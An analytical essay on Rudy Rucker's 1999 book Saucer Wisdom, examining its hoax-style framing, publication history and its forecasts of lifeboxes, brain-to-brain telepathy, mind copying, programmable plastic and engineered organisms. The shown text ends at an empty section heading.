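# Rudy Rucker's Saucer Wisdom (1999) and its forecasts of recorded minds, living machines and remade bodies

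## What kind of book is Saucer Wisdom, and how seriously are its forecasts meant?

*Saucer Wisdom* (1999), by Rudy Rucker, is an illustrated book about the next two thousand years of technology and the human body. A man named Frank Shook says that aliens take him into the future in a flying saucer, and a narrator called "Rudy Rucker" turns his notes into chapters on brain-to-brain telephones, houses that grow like gourds and people who copy themselves. Tor Books sold it as nonfiction, but Rucker now calls it a novel. The distinction matters when comparing the forecasts with later events, because Shook is an invented character and his predictions have to be attributed to someone else.

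In the 1990s Rucker, born in 1946, taught software engineering at San Jose State University in Silicon Valley. He was a mathematician by training and had written popular books on infinity and the fourth dimension. He was also a founder of cyberpunk, the 1980s movement that brought computers and street life into science fiction, and two of his novels, *Software* and *Wetware*, had won the Philip K. Dick Award. The plot of *Software* centers on an upload, a mind copied from its brain into another medium (there, a robot body), where it is supposed to keep running. Nanotechnology, which builds things by controlling single atoms and molecules, was another stock idea of the field, but it already looked stale to Rucker's circle. In *Notes for Saucer Wisdom* (2004), a working file he kept while writing the book and later posted online, his friend John Walker, a programmer, agrees in January 1997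 that "the nano thing" is nearly "worked out terrain". Rucker instead imagined femtotechnology, which would control matter below the scale of atoms.

Rucker also had a theory of fiction, transrealism, in which science fiction is built from the author's own life and the fantastic elements stand for psychological ones. In *All the Interviews*, Rucker (2016) lists his transreal novels with the years of his life that each one covers and the name he gave himself in it, such as Conrad Bunger, Felix Rayman or Jerzy Rugby. The list includes *Saucer Wisdom*, which covers 1992 to 1997 and in which he is called "Rudy Rucker".

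### From a magazine column to the nonfiction shelf

*Saucer Wisdom* grew out of one paragraph in a column Rucker wrote for bOING bOING, a small magazine edited by Mark Frauenfelder. The paragraph, in issue 15, described a lifebox, a pocket device that interviews its owner and later answers questions in the owner's place. Frauenfelder then joined Wired Books, *Wired* magazine's new publishing arm. Rucker offered the firm a book on fractals, chaos and artificial life, but the editors thought that had been done too often. Frauenfelder suggested speculation about things like the lifebox instead. In an account on Boing Boing, he recalls asking for a book about "wonderful technologies from the future". His colleagues also wanted a playful frame to explain how the author could know about them. Rucker chose a UFO, partly because he had noticed how well Whitley Strieber's abduction memoir *Communion*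 had sold.

Rucker brought Greg Gibson, a college friend and fellow author with long hair and a weathered face, to the pitch meeting and introduced him as Frank Shook, the alien contactee behind all his ideas. Gibson acted nervous and stalked out after about fifteen minutes. For a while the editors did not know whether Shook was real, until Rucker told them. Wired Books offered Rucker an advance of about $50,000, the largest of his career. He had promised Gibson two percent and paid him the thousand dollars with great resentment, but Gibson gave it back when he tired of the quarrel.

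The editors leaned towards selling the book as a true story and admitting it was a hoax after a year or so. Rucker says on his web page for *Saucer Wisdom* that the idea of lying in interviews made him uneasy, but his notes show that he was keen at first. "Yeah, let's push this," he wrote to Frauenfelder on 21 February 1997, adding that the literary hoax was a noble tradition. In June he told a *San Jose Mercury News* reporter that he was writing about a South Dakota man who insisted he was in touch with UFOs, and the paper printed it. By June 1998 he thought the hoax would probably have been "a marketing debacle".

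His accounts also differ on dates. In his 2016 preface, Rucker says he paid Gibson in March 1997, started writing just afterwards and finished a first draft in November, when Wired closed its book division. His notes date the meeting to 19 February and show him writing from 23 February to 15 September, with word counts from 600 to 84,611. The notes are more reliable because he made them as he worked. The preface has other slips, such as placing the home of the artist Dick Termes, whom Rucker visited to find an ending, in North Dakota. Rucker's diary of the visit places it in Spearfish, South Dakota.

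Tor picked up the orphaned manuscript early in 1998. Kathryn Cramer, who edited it with David Hartwell, wrote to Rucker in March that Tor would market it as popular science rather than science fiction, so it needed an entirely factual preface. She saw it as a descendant of nineteenth-century books that used a thin story to present an exposition of the future. Bruce Sterling, another cyberpunk novelist, supplied the introduction that June. Rucker told friends that Tor wanted it to make clear that the book was "not meant to be literally believed". Sterling writes, "There is no actual flying saucer." He calls the saucer a "narrative device" and the book a "nonfiction book" of popular science speculation. Rucker stays in character in his own preface, which comes next, and writes that it "doesn't matter" whether he believes everything Frank told him.

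The first edition looked like nonfiction. It had a nine-page index, a list of 57 drawings and a timeline of future history at the front, according to Author Wars' *Saucer Wisdom*, a bibliographic record. Rucker drew the pictures himself, after Hartwell argued that nobody expects polish from a man who rides in saucers. Descriptions of the book's genre have since changed. An early one on Goodreads' *Saucer Wisdom* page calls it "a work of popular science", the synopsis at Powell's, a bookseller, calls it a "non-fiction novel", and a later description on LibraryThing's *Saucer Wisdom* page calls it a "metafictional novel". Rucker's own press, Transreal Books, published it in one volume with two of his transreal novels in 2014, then separately in 2016. Night Shade Books published another separate edition in 2019.

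### How Frank's notes become chapters

Frank first approaches "Rudy" after a lecture in 1992. Two years later they have lunch in the Santa Cruz mountains, where Frank asks for two percent of the book's domestic income and all of the money from Finland. The Finnish request is an example of transrealism, based on a real incident in which Gibson saw a foreign royalty check arrive at Rucker's house and kept yelling, as a joke, that the Finnish money was his.

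At his cabin, Frank points three video cameras at three televisions in a loop and mixes in static from an empty channel, because the aliens travel as radio waves. "Rudy" asks a question about the future. Frank seems to flicker, slumps in his chair, and says he has been away for days. He explains that the aliens can travel along a second direction of time, at right angles to the ordinary one, so a long trip takes no time on Earth. He hands over a sheaf of paper. Each page has a drawing or two and a few dozen scrawled words, which are too cryptic to follow alone, so Frank talks "Rudy" through them. "Rudy" then writes the scenes, and admits to putting some of Frank's words into more accurate technical language. Cramer had complained that a man with Frank's schooling would not know what a file format was.

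The narrator, "Rudy," thinks Frank could have done the trick by writing about a stock of topics beforehand. Frank's wife Mary, listening from the kitchen, could then have picked out the right pages and slipped them to him under a tray of scrambled eggs. The one piece of evidence against this theory is a fountain pen that had a fresh cartridge and is now dry. The book never settles whether this is what happened. Frank burgles the narrator's house, disappears for two years, turns up in South Dakota, delivers his last notes on a walk around Devil's Tower and vanishes again. Three hundred dollars is also gone from the narrator's wallet. "Rudy" and some friends later copy the camera loop and get only odd pictures.

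All this doubt concerns the saucer. When "Rudy" reads the first batch of forecasts, he finds them "far richer and more original than anything I'd anticipated". The forecasts also fill most of the book. In Rucker's draft, the five chapters of Frank's notes ran to 142 pages and the seven chapters of story to 82. Some of Frank's science is real and came from Rucker's friends. For example, Frank reads aloud a passage by the astronomer Frank Drake about a pulsar in the Crab Nebula, a collapsed star whose giant radio pulses show up as extra snow on an untuned television. Walker had emailed Rucker that passage on the day Rucker began to write.

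### The Great Work and the timeline

The first question "Rudy" gives Frank is about what he calls the Great Work, the hidden purpose of Silicon Valley. He thinks it has two goals: for everyone to have "full, rich, nearly telepathic communication with everyone else", and "the creation of really intelligent machines". He adds that an answer about communication might be enough. Frank brings back a thick set of notes on communication and puts off intelligent machines to "some other time" because he would rather ask the aliens about themselves first.

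*Saucer Wisdom* has no chapter devoted to intelligent machines. Rucker had planned one, or something close to it, since in April 1997 he was sorting Frank's notes under communication, aliens, biology, robots and physics. In the finished book, the chapters of notes cover communication, aliens, biotechnology, femtotechnology and "transhumanity", and the aliens have only contempt for robots. Rucker's diary suggests a reason. On 3 February 1997, while considering ideas for his next novel, he was reluctant to write a sequel to *The Hacker and the Ants* because it would commit him to "(impossible) intelligent robots". At least that month, then, he did not believe in the narrator's second goal.

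A timeline dates Frank's visions. It begins in 2030 with piezoplastic, a fictional plastic that moves when it receives an electrical signal. Lifeboxes follow in 2040, soft plastic processors in 2070, the uvvy, a patch worn on the neck that reads and sends brain signals, in 2080, and recorded dreams in 2090. Commercial genetic engineering, pet dinosaurs and grown houses arrive between 2110 and 2125. People start remaking their own bodies around 2280, and in 2350 they program clones with lifebox files. The alla, a handheld device that makes objects and living matter on demand, appears in 3001, followed by the copying of living beings in 3003 and teleportation in 3666. By 4004 humans are themselves flying saucers around the universe, and in 4050 they move freely in the astral plane.

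Rucker put more thought into the order of these events than into their years. The first seven entries, from 2030 to 2090, are exactly ten years apart, which suggests that he spaced them evenly instead of estimating a date for each invention. The jump to 3001 also looks like a writer's choice, since Rucker had noted that it would be "cool" to write about the year 3000 just as 2000 arrived. He was slightly more cautious in his draft, which had "first attempts" at encoding a personality in 2102 and a question mark after 4050. The printed book omits both hedges.

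### What reviewers made of it

Rucker says that the book did not sell well and that its mixture of memoir, fiction and science was too subtle for the market. Critics were divided. The quotations on his web page are favorable. *Locus*, the science fiction trade magazine, praised him for showing how one technology develops out of another, which it called unusual in futurist writing, and *Asimov's* enjoyed the "near-utopian technologies". The first endorsement on the page is from Nick Herbert, a science writer whose house and conversation Rucker drew on for the character of Frank Shook.

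The page also quotes Publishers Weekly as saying, "Groove to a mind-expanding leap into the future." The full review, Publishers Weekly's *Saucer Wisdom* (1999), is less enthusiastic. Filed under nonfiction, it calls the book a "light-spirited cosmic romp" that "promises more than it delivers". It mostly lists the contents of the "dizzying narrative", from video clothes and giant gourds to teleportation. The last sentence says that some people will lose patience with the book and others "may groove to a mind-expanding leap into the future". Rucker's page leaves out the impatient readers and the word "may", so the quotation reads as a recommendation.

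An online review with no such stake, *Saucer Wisdom, Rudy Rucker*, is favorable, with reservations. Its writer found the mock confession annoying at times and most of the drawings superfluous, but thought the book's future radically different from the usual one. He also liked the way inventions spread in it, with one person having an idea, rivals improving it, and cheap copies leading to further products. He considered the book a nonfiction essay in fictional form, and thought the same gadgets would not have been credible in an ordinary novel.

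### Futurism or novel

Rucker was already calling *Saucer Wisdom* a novel around the time of publication, though the 2016 preface gives the impression that he turned to the word only after the nonfiction label had failed. In an interview headed 1990, whose answers mention a novel he finished in 1998, he is "most inclined" to call the book a transreal novel, and compares it to Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, a story told through the commentary on a poem. In the same interview he also calls it a "made-up nonfiction work" that introduces the science of his novels *Freeware* and *Realware*.

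There is a fair case for reading Saucer Wisdom as futurism, in which case every forecast is Rucker's own and he can be wrong about it. He told friends in 1998 that Frank's visions were "unrefined SF speculations of mine about what might happen", presented that way because he did not want to write a pompous book of predictions. In an introduction he drafted but dropped, he says that when the numbers for an idea don't work, he reworks the idea until they do. Walker checked his physics by email, down to the thickness of the windows in a hollow asteroid. But when it looked as though the radio waves carrying an alien would take years to arrive, Rucker wrote to Walker that he was "not above switching to esoteric futuristic physics". The dropped introduction also says that the ideas are nearly all positive "because I'm doing this for fun", so the book's optimism reflects his choice of material and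 is not evidence that he expected things to go well.

If Saucer Wisdom is a novel, its predictions belong first to the characters who make them, and Rucker need only have found them interesting. That reading suits the last pages of the timeline, where Frank Shook meets a woman called Eve and hears the voice of God. Before he began the book, Rucker wrote in his diary that the solutions he wanted to reach were "spiritual", and claims about the astral plane can't be checked. The reading suits the lifebox much less well, because Rucker makes that forecast in his own voice. He writes in his notes, "This is going to be a huge industry." Where his notes support a character's forecast in this way, it is fair to hold Rucker to the idea and roughly how it works, but not to the year.

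## How does the book expect minds to be recorded, copied and sent?

Frank's notes on communication begin with the lifebox, a product for old people who want to leave a life story without writing one. It is a black plastic box the size of a cigarette pack, with a light headset and the slogan "Remember me". The aliens show Frank a white-haired man named Ned pacing his back yard in San Jose and talking to the lifebox, which asks him questions in a pleasant female voice. People don't recall their memories in order, so the software connects them with hypertext links. A listener can later interrupt at any point and follow a link to another story. Rucker calls the result "almost like a simulation of you".

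Frank gets the aliens to skip past Ned's death to a converted garage, where two grandchildren, Billy and Sis, are playing with a copy of his lifebox. They call it Grandpa and make fun of it. Billy asks about Grandpa's first car, and the lifebox tells him about an electric Honda and the dates Ned took out in it. Sis checks that her mother can't hear and asks a question about sex. The lifebox calmly tells her that she is too young and goes back to the car. Rucker's early sketch of the device had only the question about the first car, which software could answer by following a link. To refuse Sis, the lifebox also has to take account of who is asking, but Rucker does not explain how. Ned may have recorded an instruction, the manufacturer may have added a rule for children, or the software may have worked out what Ned would have said, and only the last of these comes close to simulating him.

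A little further on, people of all ages own lifeboxes and swap links to them as introductions, as they once did with home pages. They call the linked database a context. Few people explore much of anyone else's context, but having it available makes conversation easier. Software can also use the speakers' contexts to understand their speech, and Frank scrawls "Finally machines can understand humans." The reasoning seems to be that a phrase like "the car" refers to something in the speaker's life, which a machine can't identify without information about that life.

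### Two brains on one circuit

Contexts become more important in 2080, when people begin to connect their brains by radio. Larky, a second-rate guitarist, gives a concert in San Francisco by standing still and thinking. His hood contains brain sensors borrowed from medical imaging, and sheets of piezoplastic around the hall turn the signals into pictures and music. His lover Lucy asks for a hood too. They start by sending each other colors and simple shapes, find that silently spoken words get across more easily than pictures, and eventually see through each other's eyes.

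Then they look at each other. Lucy's view of Larky's face forms in his mind, mixes with his view of her and goes back to Lucy, who returns it with her own reaction added. The feedback grows with every pass, as it does when Frank points a video camera at the television showing its picture. Both are close to a seizure when Larky learns to control it by focusing on one small detail, a nick at the corner of his mouth, and moving to another as soon as the feedback starts to build. The pair also learn to send emotions in a muted form, so that Lucy reports sadness instead of sobbing. Not all customers can manage this, so the company that sells the hoods adds an algorithm that cuts the transmission when it gets too intense. Some couples soon switch the algorithm off to make sex more exciting.

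Even with the feedback damped, people need to know each other's associations to understand the signals. Larky and Lucy can do this because they are lovers and best friends. A stranger's associations would mean nothing to either of them, so strangers exchange contexts first. The hood carries the live brain signal and ordinary hyperlinks supply the memories behind it, which together give the effect of telepathy. This is the best idea in the chapter, and it implies that a thought depends on the rest of a person's memory, so even a perfect recording of one thought would be hard to read by itself.

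The hood shrinks into a neck patch called the uvvy, and an engineer called Omid finds a way to save its signals in a block of soft plastic, which he names the S-cube after a woman called Szilvia. People start to record their dreams, and a woman named Nelda bores her friends with hers. In one dream, a baby-sized figure crawls around a rubber raft, and Nelda knows that it is her husband. Her therapist, who is inside the same recording, thinks it looks more like a girl, or maybe a lobster, because the S-cube saved the image but not Nelda's knowledge of who it was.

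Rucker had already used the uvvy in his novel *Freeware*, which he finished in February 1996. The word "radiotelepathy" also appears in the physicist Freeman Dyson's *Imagined Worlds* (1997), which Rucker reviewed for the *Washington Post*. Rucker later found the word in a letter that the poet Allen Ginsberg wrote in 1960. Dyson proposed either tiny chips implanted in the brain or living transmitters grown with the help of genes from animals such as electric eels. Rucker preferred fields that reach in from outside, to respect "the sanctity of the skin", but by 3150 the people in his book are born with an uvvy organ derived from an electric eel. Dyson also expected radiotelepathy to produce group minds, and one appears in *Saucer Wisdom* by 3400.

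### The mindfax shop

In 2102, an old, sickly man named Dak visits a San Jose shop called Endless You Mindfax. The owner, Turla, charges three glorks, coins that double as batteries, to broadcast Dak's context and DNA code to the stars. Somebody out there is supposed to grow a body from the DNA and use the context to arrange its mind. Dak has already loaded his context onto his uvvy. Turla sticks a second patch on top of it, then an S-cube, and the apparatus reads his brain and compresses the information as it goes, taking what she calls "a zettabyte of Dak" down to a petabyte.

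A zettabyte is 10^21 bytes and a petabyte is 10^15, so she shrinks Dak's data by a factor of a million. Walker had suggested by email that some future algorithm might do this without losing anything, but neither of them had such an algorithm. Walker put the human genome at about three billion base pairs, with four to a byte, so the DNA takes up about 750 million bytes, less than a millionth of the petabyte. Nearly all of the signal must therefore be Dak's mind.

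Rucker told Walker that he chose the zettabyte "mainly because I like the word"; it is not an estimate from brain science. He had found the word in *The Book of Numbers*, by the mathematicians John Conway and Richard Guy. In the finished book, "Rudy" says that he first heard of a zettabyte when Frank quoted Turla, and then looked it up in Conway and Guy.

Rucker also estimated how long such a signal would take to arrive. He assumed a 100-megahertz radio wave that carries one bit per cycle, or 10^8 bits per second. A petabyte is about 10^16 bits, so it would take about 10^8 seconds to send. That is roughly three years, but his notes give four months because he wrote a year as 3 × 10^8 seconds when it is about 3 × 10^7. The same error led him to give 300,000 years for the uncompressed zettabyte, which would take about three million. Rucker was thinking of the arrival of his alien Herman, but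 the calculation applies equally to Dak, whom Turla has promised to send a hundred times with only a small dish antenna. For the aliens, he solved the problem with extra dimensions. Herman compares the radio wave that humans detect to the blade of an ice skate, with the rest of the skater out of sight above it.

Dak asks whether he will feel it when he is reborn. Turla says he won't know it here and now, but that someday "another you will know". Although this is a sales pitch, Turla is in effect admitting that someone else will have the experience Dak is paying for.

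Herman doubts that even this will happen. As far as he knows, nobody ever decodes another creature's signal. The receiver would have to build an alien body and decipher an alien mind, and a sender who needs that much help is too primitive to have anything interesting to say. He points out that humans don't put much effort into translating the squeals of pigs. Walker objected that anyone who wants to be decoded and reborn has no reason to encrypt the message, except perhaps to keep out stupid recipients. In his notes, Rucker applies Herman's argument to people who have their bodies frozen. He asks of those who would have to thaw them, "Why would they bother, really?", given that there are too many people already. Rucker probably meant the shop as satire, since the notes also mention a cult that beams its members' DNA into space, a "cargo-cult version" of what the aliens do.

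The aliens travel as personality waves. Each wave encodes a whole being, body and mind, and turns itself back into matter on arrival, so nobody at the destination has to decode it. Much of this idea came from Walker, who had read *Freeware* in manuscript and suggested that aliens might explore the universe by broadcasting backup copies of themselves. The more densely a signal packs its information, the more it resembles random noise, so people without the right decoder would hear only static. In *Freeware*, the waves need a decoder. As Rucker summarizes the plot, soft robots called moldies learn to decrypt them, and the alien inside then takes over the moldie.

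### Sloane, Shekk and Ang Ou

The later copies all have bodies. Frank's guides to them are Perl, Goola and Balaam, three humans from the year 4004 who also travel as personality waves. They first show him Sloane, a rich old man who is dying in San Francisco in the twenty-fourth century and wants nobody to know. His assistant, Carol, has his lifebox file in an S-cube. After he dies, two technicians feed his tissues to a clone in a tank, and Carol distills "memory molecules" from his brain. His son calls during this process, and she connects him to the lifebox, which chats with him as his father. Rucker had imagined something similar for the frozen dead, who might hide their deaths and have lifebox software earn money by email to pay for the thaw.

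Carol then loads the file into the clone, who sits up and shouts, "I'm back!" He says that he has been with God and tells the staff to announce the death. He adds that his son can have everything and that he will bum around the world. Perl considers this a flaw in the method because clones of that period did not reliably behave as their originals had intended.

Two hundred years later, the person being copied no longer has to die. Boba Shekk designs characters for shows by building lifeboxes for people who never existed, and he is badly behind on a pilot called *My Mermaid*. He orders two clones of himself, known as ohmies, from "other me". They take a week to grow and arrive loaded with his lifebox file. To add the memory molecules, he infects himself with prions, which are infectious proteins, and waits ten minutes while they multiply and copy his memories. Then he sneezes on the sleeping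 clones. Real prions have no genes, though Shekk thinks his die because their "gene ends" break off. Rucker's note for this idea begins "Pop's a virus", and Pop is what he calls his father.

The ohmies work hard and have ideas close to Shekk's but never quite the same. He attributes this to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start send two minds along different paths. The three men share their income and their partners happily until Shekk decides that the clones' work is inauthentic. A few months later one of the clones, John, runs the household and insists that he is the original. The other ohmie agrees, and a year later Shekk believes it too.

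By 3400, femtotechnology can copy a living person exactly, without a lifebox or a sneeze. Ang Ou uses allas to make 1,234 copies of himself. Their brains are all alike, so the uvvy organs link them perfectly. He sees through every pair of eyes at once, shakes all his fists together and fights a mob without caring which of his bodies lives. The mob wins, accuses him of greed, has him remade as leathery creatures that can live in space, and shoots him into orbit. There he sets out to learn how a mind could turn itself into a personality wave without machinery. He expects this to take two hundred years, but it takes 266. In 3666 he teaches everyone to teleport using a mental routine, "turn, squeeze, lift", which has to be programmed into the mind first.

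### Would any of them still be you?

Rucker moves between a record that answers like a person, a new body given that record, and a complete physical copy, and his characters talk about all three as ways to live on. The record has the weakest claim to be one, and even Carol does not make that claim for it. She tells Sloane that he will be "out of circulation" until his new body is ready, although his lifebox will be talking to his son in the meantime, which implies that the lifebox is not Sloane. Frank also treats Ned as simply dead. Rucker wonders in his notes whether lifebox software could become so good "that you almost don't need a body", but he does not develop the idea. The title of his later nonfiction book, *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* (2005), still lists the lifebox and the soul separately.

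A clone with a lifebox file wakes up convinced that he is the same man. This conviction proves little, since in Shekk's household John wrongly believes that he is the original and Shekk ends up wrongly believing that he is a copy. Shekk is also still alive when his clones wake, and nobody supposes that he now sees through their eyes. Sloane's clone came about in much the same way, but he is easier to accept as Sloane, mainly because the first Sloane is gone.

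Sloane's change of character does not by itself show that the old Sloane has gone. In *Software* (1982), the copied mind goes into a robot body instead of a clone. Rucker says he modeled that book's Cobb Anderson on his father, who had just had heart bypass surgery. The operation changed his father's personality so much that it was "almost like he'd gotten a new body", but he was still Rucker's father.

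Perl argues that an exact copy is indisputably the same as the original. He says that a list of an oxygen atom's protons, neutrons and electrons describes it completely, so any other atom with the same list is the same. (He gives oxygen sixteen electrons, but it has eight.) Frank asks whether the original doesn't know that he is the original. Instead of answering, the guides connect Frank to Ang Ou's mind.

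Rucker deals with Frank's question better in his notes. He once assumed that a person with two bodies would be a single "I". Later he decided that the two would be like identical twins with the same memories, with no shared soul connecting them. Perl's atoms fit this view just as well, because two identical oxygen atoms are still two atoms, and you can destroy one without harming the other. If the copy were exact, no test could pick out the original, but a dying man would still have little reason to expect to wake up as his double.

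Rucker then asks what would happen if the twins wore uvvies. He imagines a second Rudy typing in his office at San Jose State. Rucker could see through either man's eyes but feels that he would control only one body. The two Rudys seem to be separate selves, unlike his two hands, which belong to one "I" even though each will jerk away from a hot match by itself. He speculates that the two Rudys might fuse into a higher "I", or that one might annihilate the other and keep both bodies. He decides to write about it "and see what happens".

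Ang Ou's copies have fused into one person. He could plausibly outlive any one of his bodies, since each death would cost him only a small part of himself. But this depends on the radio link between the bodies. Their likeness only makes the link clearer, and a copy of Ang Ou without an uvvy would be a separate person, like a twin. One of the aliens, who has two identical shipmates, offers Frank a religious answer: having several bodies makes you realize that one great Mind fills the cosmos. If that is true, Dak will live on in Turla and everybody else as well as in a copy, so he doesn't need to spend his three glorks on being copied.

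The case that the same person arrives is strongest for the self-extracting personality wave. Goola describes it as flipping between being solid and being a wave, which sounds like one person changing form and leaving nobody behind. Herman says that travelers experience the trip even though it takes no time for them, and Rucker writes in his notes that the aliens are "in fact conscious while being transmitted". If so, nothing interrupts their awareness the way death or distance would interrupt Dak's. Yet Herman also speaks of beings who "send out copies of themselves", and Rucker never says whether the five starfish who broadcast themselves from a tower on Herman's planet remain there afterwards. If they do, Herman is another twin who remembers a planet he has never been on.

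## What does the book put in place of computers and robots?

"Rudy" asks Frank about intelligent machines, is put off, and asks again in June 1994, hoping for something practical to balance the stories about aliens. Frank passes the question to Herman, who calls it "a stupid question". Herman sees no reason why clockwork should act like a person or an animal, and compares robot builders to people who paste cardboard to their arms and expect to fly. He shows Frank a robot whose metal arm bumps against a doorframe until it has gouged out a hole. The robot totters through and falls down a flight of stairs. Frank gives up on robots and brings home notes on biotechnology, so the second goal of the Great Work never gets a direct answer.

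Herman's examples show only that some robots have clumsy bodies. "Rudy" had asked about intelligence, which a computer might have even if it couldn't walk through a door. Herman also judges machines by the standards of his own species, whose members have no brains. Each of his cells can think, move and digest, so a machine with a separate part for every job looks primitive to him. He says "even soft robots are just machines", though he concedes that piezoplastic will help a little.

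When Frank later complains that computers are "brittle beige boxes", the narrator, "Rudy", replies that they are "going to evolve" and that biotechnology builds on them. Frank says he wouldn't call any of those future things computers. Both have a point, because silicon chips disappear from the later chapters, but the genetic engineers still work inside a simulation that runs on a large plastic processor.

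In his notes, Rucker sounds more bored by robots than hostile to them. He writes that they might clean the floor, but people want to talk to other people. He had seen a videotape from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which an elaborate machine couldn't find the wall. Mark Pauline, an artist who builds combative machines, told him that anyone rich enough to buy a home robot would already have servants, so a robot would have to do something new. Rucker and Pauline discussed robots that could spy on people, which appear in the book as dragonfly cameras. The cameras balance themselves in the air, but a person decides whom they follow.

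Rucker also had a more philosophical reason for his lack of interest. The novelist Vernor Vinge had predicted a Singularity, when computers become clever enough to design cleverer ones, and so on at an ever faster rate. Rucker saw this as a return to nature, because "Nature is computing ever and always at the maximum possible flop" (a flop is one step of arithmetic). Perl repeats the line to Frank. If it is true, a tide pool already computes as much as any machine of its size could. But people want computers to do particular calculations that answer their questions, which a tide pool doesn't do, so the engineers in *Saucer Wisdom* look for ways to get useful work out of materials that are already active.

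### Training a lump of plastic

Piezoplastic contains its own battery, which charges in sunlight. Manufacturers squeeze small beads of it into a mold and heat them until they stick together without melting. Each bead has preset rules for turning electricity into motion and motion into electricity. The first product is a slug that crawls down drains and polishes them. It crawls because thousands of beads react to their neighbors, though no bead has instructions for crawling.

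The aliens compare the slug to a sea nettle, a kind of jellyfish. Each part of the animal contracts when its neighbor does, relaxes, and is then too tired to contract again for a second or two. The pause stops the contraction from turning back, so it spreads from the center to the rim like a ripple. (They add that jellyfish are colonies with no nervous system, but a sea nettle is a single animal with a net of nerves.)

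An engineer who knows every bead's rules still can't easily predict what the whole lump will do. Shirley and Dustin, two California inventors, find a recipe for plastic with moving paisley patterns by trying one mixture after another. They call their craft limpware engineering and give the recipes away. A programmer called Jerry speeds up the search by simulating the plastic as a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to the state of its neighbors. Simulating a thousand recipes costs less than baking a thousand batches.

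Chad, a chemical engineer from Texas, finds a way to start from the behavior he wants. He needs a controller for an oil drill and has a list of rules, such as how to adjust the teeth of the bit when the temperature passes a certain point. His beads contain enormous folded molecules with tiny metal antennae, each sensitive to a different radio frequency. He repeatedly feeds a sample signal into the slug and adjusts the molecules with a radio transmitter until the slug responds correctly. Then he hits the slug hard with a wooden mallet, which breaks the bonds that would pull the molecules back to their old positions, and goes on to the next rule.

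In his notes, Rucker wonders whether anyone could program limpware at all: "You would instead convince it to do something?" Chad trains the slug by example, as researchers were already doing with neural networks in the 1990s, so he doesn't have to understand the plastic. But Rucker doesn't explain why teaching it the second rule leaves the first one intact, or how Chad knows what the slug will do in a situation he never tried.

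### The toaster and the armchair

By the late twenty-first century, small pieces of programmed plastic called sluggies have replaced silicon chips. They have to crawl about every day or their circuits fade within weeks. In one kitchen, the sluggies crawl out of their appliances in the morning and lie in the sun on the windowsill. The owner wants breakfast, so she herds them back with a wand. The toaster sluggie is slow to obey, and that evening she brings home a replacement. The new sluggie crawls into the toaster and eats the old one after a "savage, squealing struggle".

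"Rudy" is reminded of new software writing over an old program's files, but this comparison leaves out the squealing. Replacing the old sluggie to get faster toast was cruel if it could suffer, and no worse than installing an upgrade if it was only running a reflex. In his notes, Rucker calls these devices DIMs and says they aren't sentient, because they would have to be much stupider than real slugs to spend their lives pushing a switch two or three times a day. That is harder to believe in the finished scene, where they chirp and enjoy each other's company.

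A few years later, manufacturers give furniture the intelligence of a dog. A photographer's family comes home from a week away to find the chairs climbing on each other and the sofa chasing a table. The furniture has broken the dishes and run up a huge electricity bill by bathing in the studio lights. Elsewhere, a man kicks a chair, and it runs back and breaks his leg. A couch throws a cat out of the window for clawing it. After more incidents, the manufacturers make furniture stupid again.

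The furniture is the closest Rucker comes to a story of machines out of control. It wants light, which is its food, and it hits back when something hurts it. Nobody programmed it to misbehave, so both motives seem to have come with the dog-like intelligence. A chair can't make more chairs, so the problem goes away once the factories stop. A chair with a dog's mind also has no great advantage that would tempt a rival company to keep selling it.

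### Animals and plants as products

In Saucer Wisdom, engineers edit wetware, the genetic program from which an organism grows, to make living things that do the work of machines. The first product, from a company called Biobot, is Big Tongue, which licks floors clean. It combines a cow's tongue with the nervous system of a flatworm and the digestive tract of a shrew. In Rucker's notes, it was still a "robot maid", and its inventor, Saleem, hinted at a follow-up that would work as a burglar and assassin. In the finished book, Saleem tells investors that it is "not a robot" and that people rightly mistrust machines.

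Saleem's sales pitch contradicts itself. He says that Big Tongue is our kin and cares about us, but also that it ranks below a goldfish and nobody needs to feel guilty about using it. A customer named Suzanna tests Big Tongue and a plastic slug on spilled yogurt. The slug moves faster, but Big Tongue cleans more thoroughly and digests the yogurt, while she has to squeeze the slug out over the sink.

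Biobot's engineers, Gene and Jean, use an editor that shows DNA at several levels. At the lowest level, a bumblebee's DNA is a double helix of spheres. At the second, it looks like a machine of springs and gears that weaves pictures of legs and eyes. At the fourth, the bee's body parts sit along a short spindle beside film loops of its behavior, such as flower-seeking and mating. Gene, who hates his neighbors' noise, makes thirty copies of the ear. He then drops to the third level, a graph of the ear's response to sound, and raises the curve at sixty cycles per second, the hum of an electric motor. The engineers add a barnacle's glue glands so the bee can jam the motor, and toad venom so anyone it stings will forget what happened.

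The layers come from programming, where people write in a readable language and software translates it into machine instructions. Programmers can rely on this because other people designed the language and the translator, but nobody designed the bee, and its genome has no separate section for each behavior. A single gene can affect several parts of the body, so an edit to the ears might change something else. In the book the edit works perfectly, but during a test a bee stings a gardener, a passing car breaks his leg, and Biobot compensates him and drops the product.

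When Biobot's technology leaks out, it becomes a pet design kit called Phido. Two children start with a pit bull, and the software shows them nine mutations. They pick their favorite, get nine mutations of that, and repeat this until they have a friendly purple dog with orange spots, which a company then grows for them. Dona, a teenager, reads far enough into the help files to make dinosaurs. She gives six small ones part of a dachshund's brain, but they bite everyone and she decides to kill them. Her new boyfriend, Chu, points out that she should let the software test how each mutant behaves instead of just looking at its body. This is good engineering advice, because an animal's looks are a poor guide to whether it will bite. Within a year they have a tame Tyrannosaurus.

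Some living products spread on their own, which testing an animal's temper doesn't prevent. Amparo and Jose Gutierrez, a farming couple in Gilroy, California, buy seeds for knifeplants, which draw metal from the landfill under their fields and grow it into blades with wooden handles. The first crop sells well. Three years later the plants have seeded themselves everywhere, the soil has run short of metal and the knives are too brittle to sell. Jose finds a dead, slashed deer among the rusting stalks. He and Amparo reclaim the land by planting an engineered garlic aggressive enough to crowd out the knifeplants. Rucker doesn't ask what they would do if the garlic spread too. The knifeplants are less intelligent than the armchairs but much harder to get rid of, because they reproduce without a factory.

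In *Saucer Wisdom*, people eventually alter their own bodies. At a juice bar in 2297, teenagers wear tails, tentacles and necklaces of living fingers. A careless amateur gives a girl too much growth hormone with her new antler, and she ages about six months in a few minutes. She survives by eating all the fruit in the room. A farmer has two extra hands that run along behind him and milk the cows, and his son has become a merman. The farmer, who is Black, asks whether his son's fiancée is Black too, and his son tells him she is green.

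### How an alla works

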